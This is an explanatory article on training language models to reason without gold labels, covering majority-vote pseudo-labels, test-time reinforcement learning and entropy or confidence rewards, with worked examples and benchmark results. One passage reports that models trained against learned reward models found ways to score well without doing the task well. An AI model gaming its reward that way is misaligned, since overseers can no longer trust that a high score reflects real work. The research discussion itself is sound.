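# Self-consistency and entropy minimisation for improving reasoning without labels: what they rely on and when they fail

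## Training a reasoning model when no answers are available

Self-consistency and entropy minimisation are techniques for improving a language model's answers without knowing which answers are correct. Self-consistency runs the model several times on the same problem and takes its most common answer. Entropy minimisation adjusts the model to make it more certain of its own predictions. Neither was first used to train reasoning, but since about 2025 researchers have widely used both for that purpose. Training rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, or for being confident, which makes such outputs more likely. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so it applies less to other subjects and to the strongest systems of late 2026.

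### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The resulting probability distribution over all the outputs the model could produce for a prompt is called its policy, and one output sampled from it is called a rollout. On a reasoning problem, a rollout consists of a reasoning trace, where the model works through the problem, followed by a final answer, usually in a fixed place so that a program can extract it.

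Since sampling is random, the same prompt yields different traces and sometimes different answers. Many traces can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that lead to it.

The examples from here on use two toy problems, both with the correct answer 12. On problem A, the model answers 12, 10 and 8 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On problem B, it answers 10, 12 and 8 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its most likely answer is wrong.

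### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Training a reasoning model usually requires a gold label, a reference answer known to be correct, for every problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) set out this method. A program compared the model's final answer with the gold label in mathematics and ran the model's code against test cases in programming contests. A rollout earned reward for a correct result and for keeping to the required format, and nobody graded the reasoning trace. Each training step drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, so it used roughly 200,000 questions with checkable answers. The accuracy of a single rollout on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

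The rule that turned rewards into parameter changes was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the rollouts for one problem with each other. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a wrong step in a rollout that still ends correctly gets as much credit as a correct one.

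Suppose five of ten rollouts on problem A are correct, as the probabilities predict, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. On problem B only three rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so the advantages are about +1.53 for the correct rollouts and −0.65 for the rest. Correct rollouts are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If all ten rollouts are correct, or all ten wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step. The rewards in this formula don't have to come from a gold label.

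### Why gold labels run short

Gold labels are easy to get for school mathematics but hard to get at about the level where strong models still have something to learn. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists across the field. Each problem needed an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day, and people in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. The best AI agent nevertheless got 98% of them right, at under $3 a problem. A model that succeeds in nearly every rollout would gain very little from training on these problems with GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between rollouts of the same problem.

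Experts also make mistakes when they write such problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. In a set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory, the auditors repaired the question or the reference solution in 29 cases and discarded one more. On three benchmarks built from published exercises, they examined 152 cases in which the grader had rejected every attempt by a strong model, and attributed only four to the model. Faulty labels are likely to be concentrated in such cases, so the proportion does not carry over to the benchmarks as a whole. Some of the faults lay in the automatic grader, which in one case rejected P/(3√6) because the reference solution gave the same quantity as √6P/18. In training, each such fault would reward a wrong answer or penalise a right one. *DeepSeekMath*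 similarly warns that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on solutions to mathematics problems, are wrong despite careful work by trained annotators.

A learned judge is no easy way out either. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, models found ways to score well on them without doing the task well. And on questions that no person can answer, gold labels do not exist at all. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give both reasons, cost and the approaching limit of human expertise, for the interest in training without labels. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the checked-answer training described above.)

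He et al. divide the rewards that can replace known answers into two types. External rewards draw on something outside the model, such as running code or checking a proof. Intrinsic rewards use only the model's own outputs or probabilities.

Training on self-made labels takes a target for each problem from the model's current outputs and updates the model towards it, as test-time reinforcement learning does with the majority answer. Label search instead chooses labels for a whole dataset jointly, so that they are coherent under the model, before any training on them.

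### Measuring spread and accuracy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy of the answers on problem A is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

or 1.03 with natural logarithms. A certain answer has entropy zero, and three equally likely answers have 1.58 bits. If training moved the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, entropy would fall to 0.57 bits, whichever answer received the 0.9. Problem B has exactly the same entropy as problem A, because the formula takes in the probabilities and not the answers they belong to. The formula also applies to the choice of each next token, so one can speak of the entropy of a model's answers or of its entropy token by token.

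Accuracy needs three measures: the accuracy of one sample (pass@1), the accuracy of the majority answer among k samples (maj@k), and the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct (pass@k). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes pass@k as the score of a model when an oracle picks its best sample, and gives an unbiased estimator for it. If c of the n samples for a problem are correct, with n greater than k, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct samples out of ten, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

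| | Problem A | Problem B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the answers | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits |
| pass@1 | 50% | 30% |
| maj@3 (ties broken at random) | 56% | 28% |
| maj@k for very large k | 100% | 0% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 94% |

On problem B, voting makes the model worse, although a correct answer almost always turns up among eight samples.

Real models show the same gaps between the measures. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced Minerva, a family of models trained on mathematical text. On MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% when it took the likeliest token at every step, 43.4% by majority vote over 256 samples, and 84.5% on pass@256. Majority voting had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples, while pass@k kept rising because it needs only one correct sample per problem. For problems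 with exactly one correct sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of those samples had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They estimated that pass@256 would still be above 68% if such samples were excluded.

In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised maj@k on two mathematics benchmarks but not pass@k. This suggests that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, even though the reward ultimately came from gold labels.

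### Certainty as a teacher in classification

The idea of learning from a model's own certainty comes from classification, where a network sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio proposed fitting the labelled examples while also lowering the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled ones, with a weight λ on the entropy term. They stressed that unlabelled inputs carry no information about classes without an assumption about how the two relate, and they assumed that classes form well-separated groups. If so, the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another, should lie where data are sparse. A classifier that is unsure about many inputs has its boundary in a dense region, and lowering entropy tends to move the boundary to a sparse one.

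On artificial data with two clusters, the method cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. Grandvalet and Bengio then made the assumption false by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. The method did no harm there, because they had chosen λ by testing on labelled examples and ended up with a value close to zero. Without any labels, they could not have used such tests to lower λ.

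Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, achieved much the same effect with a simpler method. The network took its most likely class for each unlabelled image as a pseudo-label and trained on it as if it were true. Lee argued that this amounts to minimising entropy, since it pushes the leading class towards probability 1. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, error fell from 21.9% to 16.2%. The weight on pseudo-labels started at zero and rose gradually, so the network first learned from true labels alone.

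*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed the labels from this stage altogether. It adapts a trained classifier to blurred or noisy pictures as they arrive, which is called test-time adaptation. Minimising entropy on a single picture has a trivial solution, putting all the probability on whichever class already leads, so Tent works on batches of pictures and changes less than 1% of the parameters. On a corrupted version of the ImageNet photographs, it reduced error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the best simple alternative, re-estimating the network's normalisation statistics. But when a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, its error was 71.3% before adaptation, so most of the guesses Tent could make it more certain about were wrong, and its error rose to 79.8%.

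### Self-consistency as a way of answering

The other precursor involved no training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 rollouts per question, ignored the reasoning in each, and returned the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple choice but not essays.

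The same experiments tested whether confidence could improve the vote by weighting each answer by the probability of its rollout, corrected for length. This gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to its solutions. The Minerva researchers likewise found voting much better than picking the likeliest sample. Confidence did help Chen and colleagues, who generated 100 candidate programs per problem and solved 44.5% of problems by choosing the one with the highest average token probability, against 37.7% with a single attempt. Agreement between rollouts and confidence within one rollout are related signals, but they can favour different answers.

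*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, with enough samples, the majority answer is the one with the highest total probability across all reasoning traces. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) adds the corollary relevant to problem B: if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the probability that the vote returns the correct answer tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

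### What replaces the sparse boundary for text

The classification argument does not obviously apply to mathematics problems. Problems whose answer is 12 do not form a cluster, and changing one number in a question can change its answer while leaving the text almost identical, so there is no boundary between inputs that training could move into a gap.

Training without answers relies on an assumption about errors. Wang, Wei and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The Minerva researchers shared the intuition that there are many ways to get a question wrong and few to get it right. On this basis, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, adapted entropy minimisation to text by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and measuring entropy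 over the groups. They support this approach by citing a strong negative correlation between that entropy and accuracy. Even with such a correlation across many questions, the model can be consistently wrong on individual ones, for instance because most of its traces misread the problem in the same way.

So the new assumption is about the model as much as the data, and it can hold on one problem and fail on the next. As a rough indication of how often it fails, the majority answer of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model was wrong on more than half of the MATH problems. Comparing maj@256 with pass@256, even after discounting lucky answers, suggests that about a quarter or more of all the problems resemble problem B, in that the model could reach the correct answer by sound reasoning but a wrong answer got more votes. For PaLM on the easier GSM8K, the majority was right about three times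 in four. Without gold labels, the answer counts can't be used to tell problem A from problem B, because the leading answer has half the votes in both.

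## Using the majority answer as the label

A method that trains on the majority answer uses the model's most common answer as the pseudo-label for both problem A and problem B. If we consider each problem separately, this training improves the model's performance on A and worsens it on B.

### The loop

Every version of the method runs through the same steps:

1. Sample several rollouts for a problem whose answer is unknown.
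2. Extract the final answer from each rollout with a program.
3. Count the answers and make the most frequent one the pseudo-label.
4. Compare each rollout with the pseudo-label. Either keep the matching traces as training text, or give each rollout a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the model's parameters.
6. Repeat, either with the same labels or with a new vote from the updated model.

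For steps 2 and 3, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, read each rollout's answer from the last box in its final 400 characters. Rollouts without a readable answer had no vote and earned a reward of 0, and ties went to whichever answer appeared first. At the start of training, about a third of the base model's rollouts had no readable answer, so this kind of reward also trains the model to finish its solution and put the answer in the right place.

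Suppose eight rollouts on problem A give 12 four times, 10 three times and 8 once. The pseudo-label is then 12, so four rollouts get a reward of 1 and four get 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. The correct answer is 12, so gold labels would give the same rewards and advantages. On problem B the most common answer is 10, which is wrong, so the majority-vote rewards differ from those gold labels would give.

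| Problem | Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with pseudo-label | Advantage with gold label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 (correct) | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| A | 10 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 8 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 10 | 4 | +1 | −0.77 |
| B | 12 (correct) | 3 | −1 | +1.29 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −1 | −0.77 |

The vote can also go wrong by chance. The pseudo-label on problem A is correct about 68% of the time with eight votes and about 97% with 64. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these chance errors from the failure on problem B, where more votes make the wrong label more certain. For problems with two possible answers, they prove that the error due to chance is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of votes and ρ is the probability of a correct rollout. With 65 votes, the label is wrong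 less than 1% of the time if ρ = 0.7 and more than 99% of the time if ρ = 0.3.

### Fine-tuning on traces that reach the majority answer

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, applied the loop to PaLM, the larger model from the original self-consistency experiments. They sampled 32 rollouts for each training question and fine-tuned the model on every rollout that ended in the majority answer. Each of these went into the training data in four formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning. They computed the labels only once.

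The method does not filter out wrong majorities. It relies on the observation that majority answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct. Each question adds one training example for every trace that reaches the majority answer, so a narrow majority, which is less likely to be correct, adds fewer examples than a near-unanimous one.

Training raised the accuracy of a single answer on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that the model had reached by voting before training. Voting with the trained model gave 82.1%. Accuracy also rose on six datasets not used in training. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning text. When Huang and colleagues trained on the answers alone, GSM8K accuracy reached only 61.6%.

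*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) later tested the same recipe and found that the gap between self-made and gold labels varies. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fine-tuning one model on traces that matched its own majority answer raised accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 5.5 for traces selected with gold labels. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 9.0 points with its own labels and 10.5 with gold ones. On GSM8K, that model gained more from its own labels (3.7 points) than from gold ones (1.7), so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

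### Preferring consistent answers to inconsistent ones

Fine-tuning on the winning traces makes no use of the losing ones. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used both, with a technique named direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For each problem they drew eight rollouts and paired one that reached the most common answer, y⁺, with one that reached the least common answer, y⁻. The loss for a pair is

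L = −w log σ(β log[M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺)] − β log[M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻)]) − (αw/|y⁺|) log M(y⁺)

M is the probability of an output under the model being trained, and M₀ is its probability under the model that produced the samples. σ is the logistic function, |y⁺| is the length of the preferred output, and α and β are constants. The first term widens the gap between the two outputs, and the second keeps the preferred one likely in absolute terms. The weight w is the difference in votes divided by the number of rollouts. With the counts above, w = (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375 on both problems.

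On problem B, the resulting pair ranks 10 above 8. Both are wrong, and the correct answer, which got three votes, is not in the pair. The loss still reinforces 10, but it doesn't directly penalise the correct answer as the GRPO version does.

Prasad and colleagues also discarded problems on which the leading answer had less than half the votes. This threshold mattered a good deal on MATH, where Llama-3 8B started at 14.5% accuracy. It reached 15.4% with a very low threshold and 6,700 pairs, and 17.4% with a threshold of half the votes and 1,800 pairs. A threshold of 70% gave the cleanest pairs but left only about 700, and accuracy was 14.8%. The researchers chose the threshold and when to stop training by testing on problems with gold labels, so the procedure did use correct answers, though not in the training data.

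The method works in rounds, with the model from one round supplying the labels for the next.

| Llama-3 8B, single answer | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Preference training, one round | 61.0% | 17.4% |
| Preference training, two rounds | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' method, two rounds | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Preference training with gold labels, two rounds | 64.3% | 20.3% |

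A third round added less than half a point. The second round had brought single answers closer to the vote, but voting accuracy fell from 71.5% after the first round to 71.1% after the second on GSM8K, and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH.

### Reinforcement learning with a fresh vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) takes a new majority vote each time a question comes up in training. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 rollouts per question from the current model and give each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. To save computation, they use only 32 of the 64 rollouts for the GRPO update.

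The training questions are the test questions without their answers. Zuo and colleagues ran the method separately on each benchmark, with 80 passes for AIME 2024, 30 for AMC (another set of American competition problems) and 10 for MATH-500. The final score therefore measures how well a model adapts to questions it has already seen many times, whereas an ordinary benchmark score measures performance on new questions. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others, where it also improved substantially. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found the same for two smaller models on almost all combinations of training and test benchmarks.

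### Fixed and refreshed labels

A fixed label on problem B stays wrong however much the model improves, but a refreshed label can change. If training on other problems makes 12 more likely than 10, the next vote returns 12, and later updates strengthen the correct answer. On problem A, refreshing can instead replace a correct label with a wrong one. Refreshing also removes any fixed standard, because the model's outputs determine both the answers and the label that scores them. The reward can therefore rise as the outputs agree on any answer, right or wrong, and training can eventually collapse this way.

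As a model changes during training, it may stop giving the answer used as an old label. All its rollouts then earn 0, so every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. When the label is instead the majority answer among the same rollouts that GRPO uses, at least one rollout always matches the label.

Zuo and colleagues credit refreshing the labels with much of TTRL's success. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, single-sample accuracy and 16-vote accuracy rose together, so the labels improved along with the model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) casts doubt on how much refreshing contributes, reporting that labels fixed in advance by a vote of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B led to about the same performance as refreshed ones, with more stable training. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate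 as fresh ones but produced an update containing much less of what gold labels would have contributed. The first finding concerns a whole run and the second the content of single updates, and they come from different models. Refreshing probably makes each update more useful but makes a long run somewhat less stable.

How often to recompute the majority vote is a separate choice from how to update the model. In their work on the reliability of votes, Wang and colleagues use preference pairs like Prasad's and recompute the vote at every update.

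### TTRL's results

Zuo and colleagues tested six main models. Besides the mathematics benchmarks, they used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Accuracy of one sample, before → after TTRL | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
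| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (without extended thinking) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On AIME, five of the six models at least doubled their score, though the benchmark has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Among the additional models, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, even though it had already gone through expensive training in reasoning. The weakest ones gained little or nothing. DeepSeek-Math-7B moved from 1.9% to 2.5% and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero, although both improved by about ten points on MATH-500.

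The results on GPQA are much weaker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B apparently gained 1.2 points, but Du and colleagues report 27.8% before training and the same 26.1% after it, which would make the change a loss of 1.7 points. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the untrained model was near chance on either baseline and had little accuracy for training to improve on. Stronger or more general models did better. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TTVS* that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 36.4% to 48.5% on GPQA.

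The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gained only 7.2 points on MATH-500 in the same experiments, from 70.4% to 77.6%, far less than the untuned Qwen models in the table. The starting score also depends on how tokens are chosen during evaluation. When Zuo and colleagues took the most likely token at every step instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME both before and after TTRL. Some of the largest gains may therefore reflect low baselines.

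### Comparison with gold labels and with the initial vote

To test how much the lack of gold labels lowers accuracy, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions with those labels and compared this with TTRL on the same questions. The two accuracy curves were close. Both runs trained on the test set, so the comparison provides little evidence about performance on new problems.

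Wilson and colleagues tested how training with majority labels affects accuracy on new problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with gold labels and once with majority labels, and tested it on MATH-500, which hardly overlaps with the training data. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single sample had risen by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with gold labels. These were short runs on one model, but they suggest that majority labels capture most of the improvement in single answers and a much smaller part of the improvement in voting accuracy.

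Training on majority-vote labels can make a model's single samples more accurate than its initial majority vote, even though the labels at the start are no better than that vote. After TTRL training, single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate on AMC than the untrained model's vote over 16 samples. Single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat that model's initial 64-sample vote on every benchmark tested.

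In the 2022 results for PaLM, a single answer after fine-tuning beat the model's vote before fine-tuning on three of six benchmarks, for example by 93.0% to 90.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. These results do not quite fit Zuo and colleagues' description of the initial vote as the limit of traditional self-training, in which the labels stay fixed. Refreshed labels may help a model pass its initial vote, but they can't be the only reason. Training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, even when the labels are fixed.

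### Why most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct (label accuracy), but 92% of the rollouts received the same reward as they would have under the gold label (reward accuracy).

Reward accuracy can exceed label accuracy because, even when the label is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly earns 0. Suppose none of eight rollouts reaches the correct answer, two of them agree on 7, and the other six each give a different answer. All eight would earn 0 under the gold label. If 7 is the pseudo-label, two earn 1 and six earn 0, so six of the eight rewards are right, and reward accuracy on this problem is 75% although label accuracy is zero.

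In general, a wrong label produces two kinds of wrong reward: a 1 for each rollout that gave the winning answer, and a 0 for each rollout that was actually correct. If these make up shares f and c of the rollouts, then

reward accuracy = 1 − f − c

Both f and c are small when answers are scattered. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's outputs. If 8% of all rewards were wrong, all of them on the 63% of problems with wrong labels, then f and c together averaged about 13% on those problems. In the eight rollouts on problem B, however, f is 4/8 and c is 3/8, so reward accuracy is 12.5%.

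On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers can only spread over a few options. If eight rollouts split 3, 2, 2 and 1 over four options and the correct option has two votes, only three of the eight rewards are right. This may partly explain why weak models gained so little on GPQA.

Zuo and colleagues call the effect a "Lucky Hit" and consider it a main reason TTRL works on hard problems. They note that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes, and more varied ones. During training, reward accuracy stayed above 75% even though label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

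These percentages overstate the quality of the signal. The untrained model answered AIME questions correctly in about 13% of its samples, so a rule that gave every rollout zero would have had a reward accuracy of roughly 87% without providing any training signal. The few wrong rewards can also have a disproportionate effect. In the example with two votes for 7, gold labels would produce no update, since all the rewards are equal. With the pseudo-label, the two rollouts that answered 7 get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the update reinforces only 7, which is wrong.

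*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) traces this problem to the way GRPO normalises rewards. If a share f of the rollouts give the most common answer, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1 when half the rollouts agree, 1.73 when a quarter do and 2.24 when a sixth do. Each winning rollout therefore has a stronger influence on the model when agreement is weaker. Prasad and colleagues' weighting does the opposite, giving a pair a small weight when the difference in votes is small.

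Majority labels also leave correct answers unrewarded when they are in the minority. Du and colleagues object that a single label discards the rest of the vote, so a correct answer with four votes gets no reward if a wrong one has seven. In TTRL, correct rollouts get a positive reward only when the label is right, which was the case for 37% of the AIME problems at the start. High reward accuracy limits how much of the remaining signal is false, but wrong labels can still do harm.

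### When TTRL fails, according to its developers

Zuo and colleagues name two conditions for failure, one of which is a poor choice of training settings. On AIME 2024, runs with an unsuitable batch size or sampling temperature (which controls how random the samples are) failed, and the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high. Small, difficult datasets also needed more passes. A practitioner can measure entropy and the leading answer's share of the votes without gold labels, and so notice a run that never settles, but these measures would not reveal a run that settles on wrong answers.

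The other condition is that the model has too little prior knowledge of the task. To test this, the researchers split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. The starting scores were similar, so the untrained model's accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Accuracy improved on all five levels, so this is evidence of smaller gains on harder problems, not outright failure.

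Responses also became shorter, from about 2,340 tokens to 620 on the easiest level and from 1,750 to 990 on the hardest. Since responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, some of the improvement may come from solutions that now finish within the limit.

### Which tasks allow a vote

Like self-consistency, all these methods need final answers that a program can compare. Even with numbers, if the program doesn't treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, it splits the vote between them, and a third answer may become the label. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such training, reports that researchers have extended consensus rewards to problems that combine text and images.

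Rollouts agree less often when answers are longer. Prasad and colleagues also trained on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each answer is a complete table of houses and their occupants, and two rollouts agree only if every cell matches. The researchers had to double the number of rollouts to 16 and, in the first round, accept any answer with at least two votes. Accuracy still rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, with nearly all of the gain on the easier puzzles. For tasks with no single answer to extract, such as writing a summary, they suggest a looser measure of consistency, but they did not test one.

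## Rewarding low entropy and high confidence

A confidence reward is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it writes, so unlike a vote, it can be applied to outputs without comparable final answers, such as computer programs or essays. Most confidence rewards can also score a single rollout, while a vote takes several.

### The formulas

The table gives the reward for one rollout under each measure. He and colleagues collected most of these measures. pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, yₜ is the token the model drew there, T is the length of the rollout, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary (about 150,000 for Qwen2.5 models). For every measure, a higher value means more confidence.

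| Measure | Reward for one rollout | Plain meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-level entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) | How decided the model is at each step, averaged over the rollout |
| Trajectory log-probability | Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | How likely this exact text was |
| Whole-sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | The same, without the logarithm |
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V pₜ(v)) | How far the next-token probabilities are from uniform |
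| Probability gap | Average of (largest pₜ − second largest pₜ) over the answer's tokens | How clearly the first choice beats the second |
| Share of the answer group | Rollouts with an equivalent answer / all rollouts | How many rollouts agree with this one |

Researchers sometimes sum the first measure over the rollout instead of averaging it, and sometimes average the second instead of summing it. This choice affects whether the reward favours shorter or longer rollouts.

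Rewarding a rollout's whole-sequence probability ranks rollouts in the same order as rewarding its logarithm, but GRPO's advantages also depend on the size of the differences between rewards. With probability as the reward, if one of eight rollouts is a thousand times likelier than any other, which is common for long texts, its advantage is about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each, however much their probabilities differ.

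Self-certainty and entropy both measure how far the model's next-token distribution p is from the uniform distribution U, but they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with its arguments in opposite orders. Self-certainty is KL(U‖p), averaged over positions. The reverse, KL(p‖U), equals log V − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy, so maximising it is the same as minimising entropy. The two measures can disagree about which distribution is more confident. With four tokens at probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy is 0.24 bits and self-certainty is 3.0 bits. At 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the model is evenly split between two tokens and entropy rises to 1.0 bit, but self-certainty also rises, to 5.1 bits. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

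### Confident tokens with scattered answers, and the reverse

Suppose a rollout on problem A has 100 tokens and the model assigns probability 1 to all but one of them. At that token, which comes early in the trace, the model samples one of three methods with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which lead to the answers 12, 10 and 8. The average token entropy is 1.49/100, or about 0.015 bits, but the entropy of the answers is still 1.49 bits.

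Now suppose the model chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 99 positions and then always answers 12. The average token entropy is 0.99 bits, 66 times higher than before, but the entropy of the answers is zero.

The general relation is

entropy of rollouts = entropy of answers + average entropy of the rollouts that share an answer

The left side equals both the expected sum of the token entropies and the expected negative log-probability of a rollout. The first case gives 1.49 = 1.49 + 0 and the second 99 = 0 + 99. Training on token probabilities can therefore lower the total just by making the wording more predictable, without changing which answers the model gives. Training on the answers themselves acts on the first term on the right.

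### EMPO: entropy over answers

Zhang and colleagues' entropy-minimised policy optimisation (EMPO) minimises entropy over answers by rewarding each rollout with the fraction of rollouts that give an equivalent answer. When eight rollouts split four, three and one, the rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. With majority-vote rewards, the advantages are +1, −1 and −1. The correct answer on problem B, which came second with three votes, is therefore penalised less under EMPO, but a correct answer with a single vote would be penalised more.

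The researchers train only on questions whose answer entropy lies between two thresholds, to discourage the model from settling on a common wrong answer. Very scattered answers are unreliable, and near-unanimous ones leave little to learn and encourage overconfidence. Problems A and B have the same entropy, so no thresholds can separate them.

The training questions, 20,000 in mathematics and 18,000 from a broad set of subjects, were separate from the test questions. In mathematics, pattern-matching rules grouped the answers. For the other subjects, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model judged whether two answers were equivalent. It compared rollouts only with each other, not with gold labels, but the method still relied on an outside model.

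| Accuracy | Before | EMPO | GRPO with gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five mathematics benchmarks | 28.1% | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics benchmarks | 30.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
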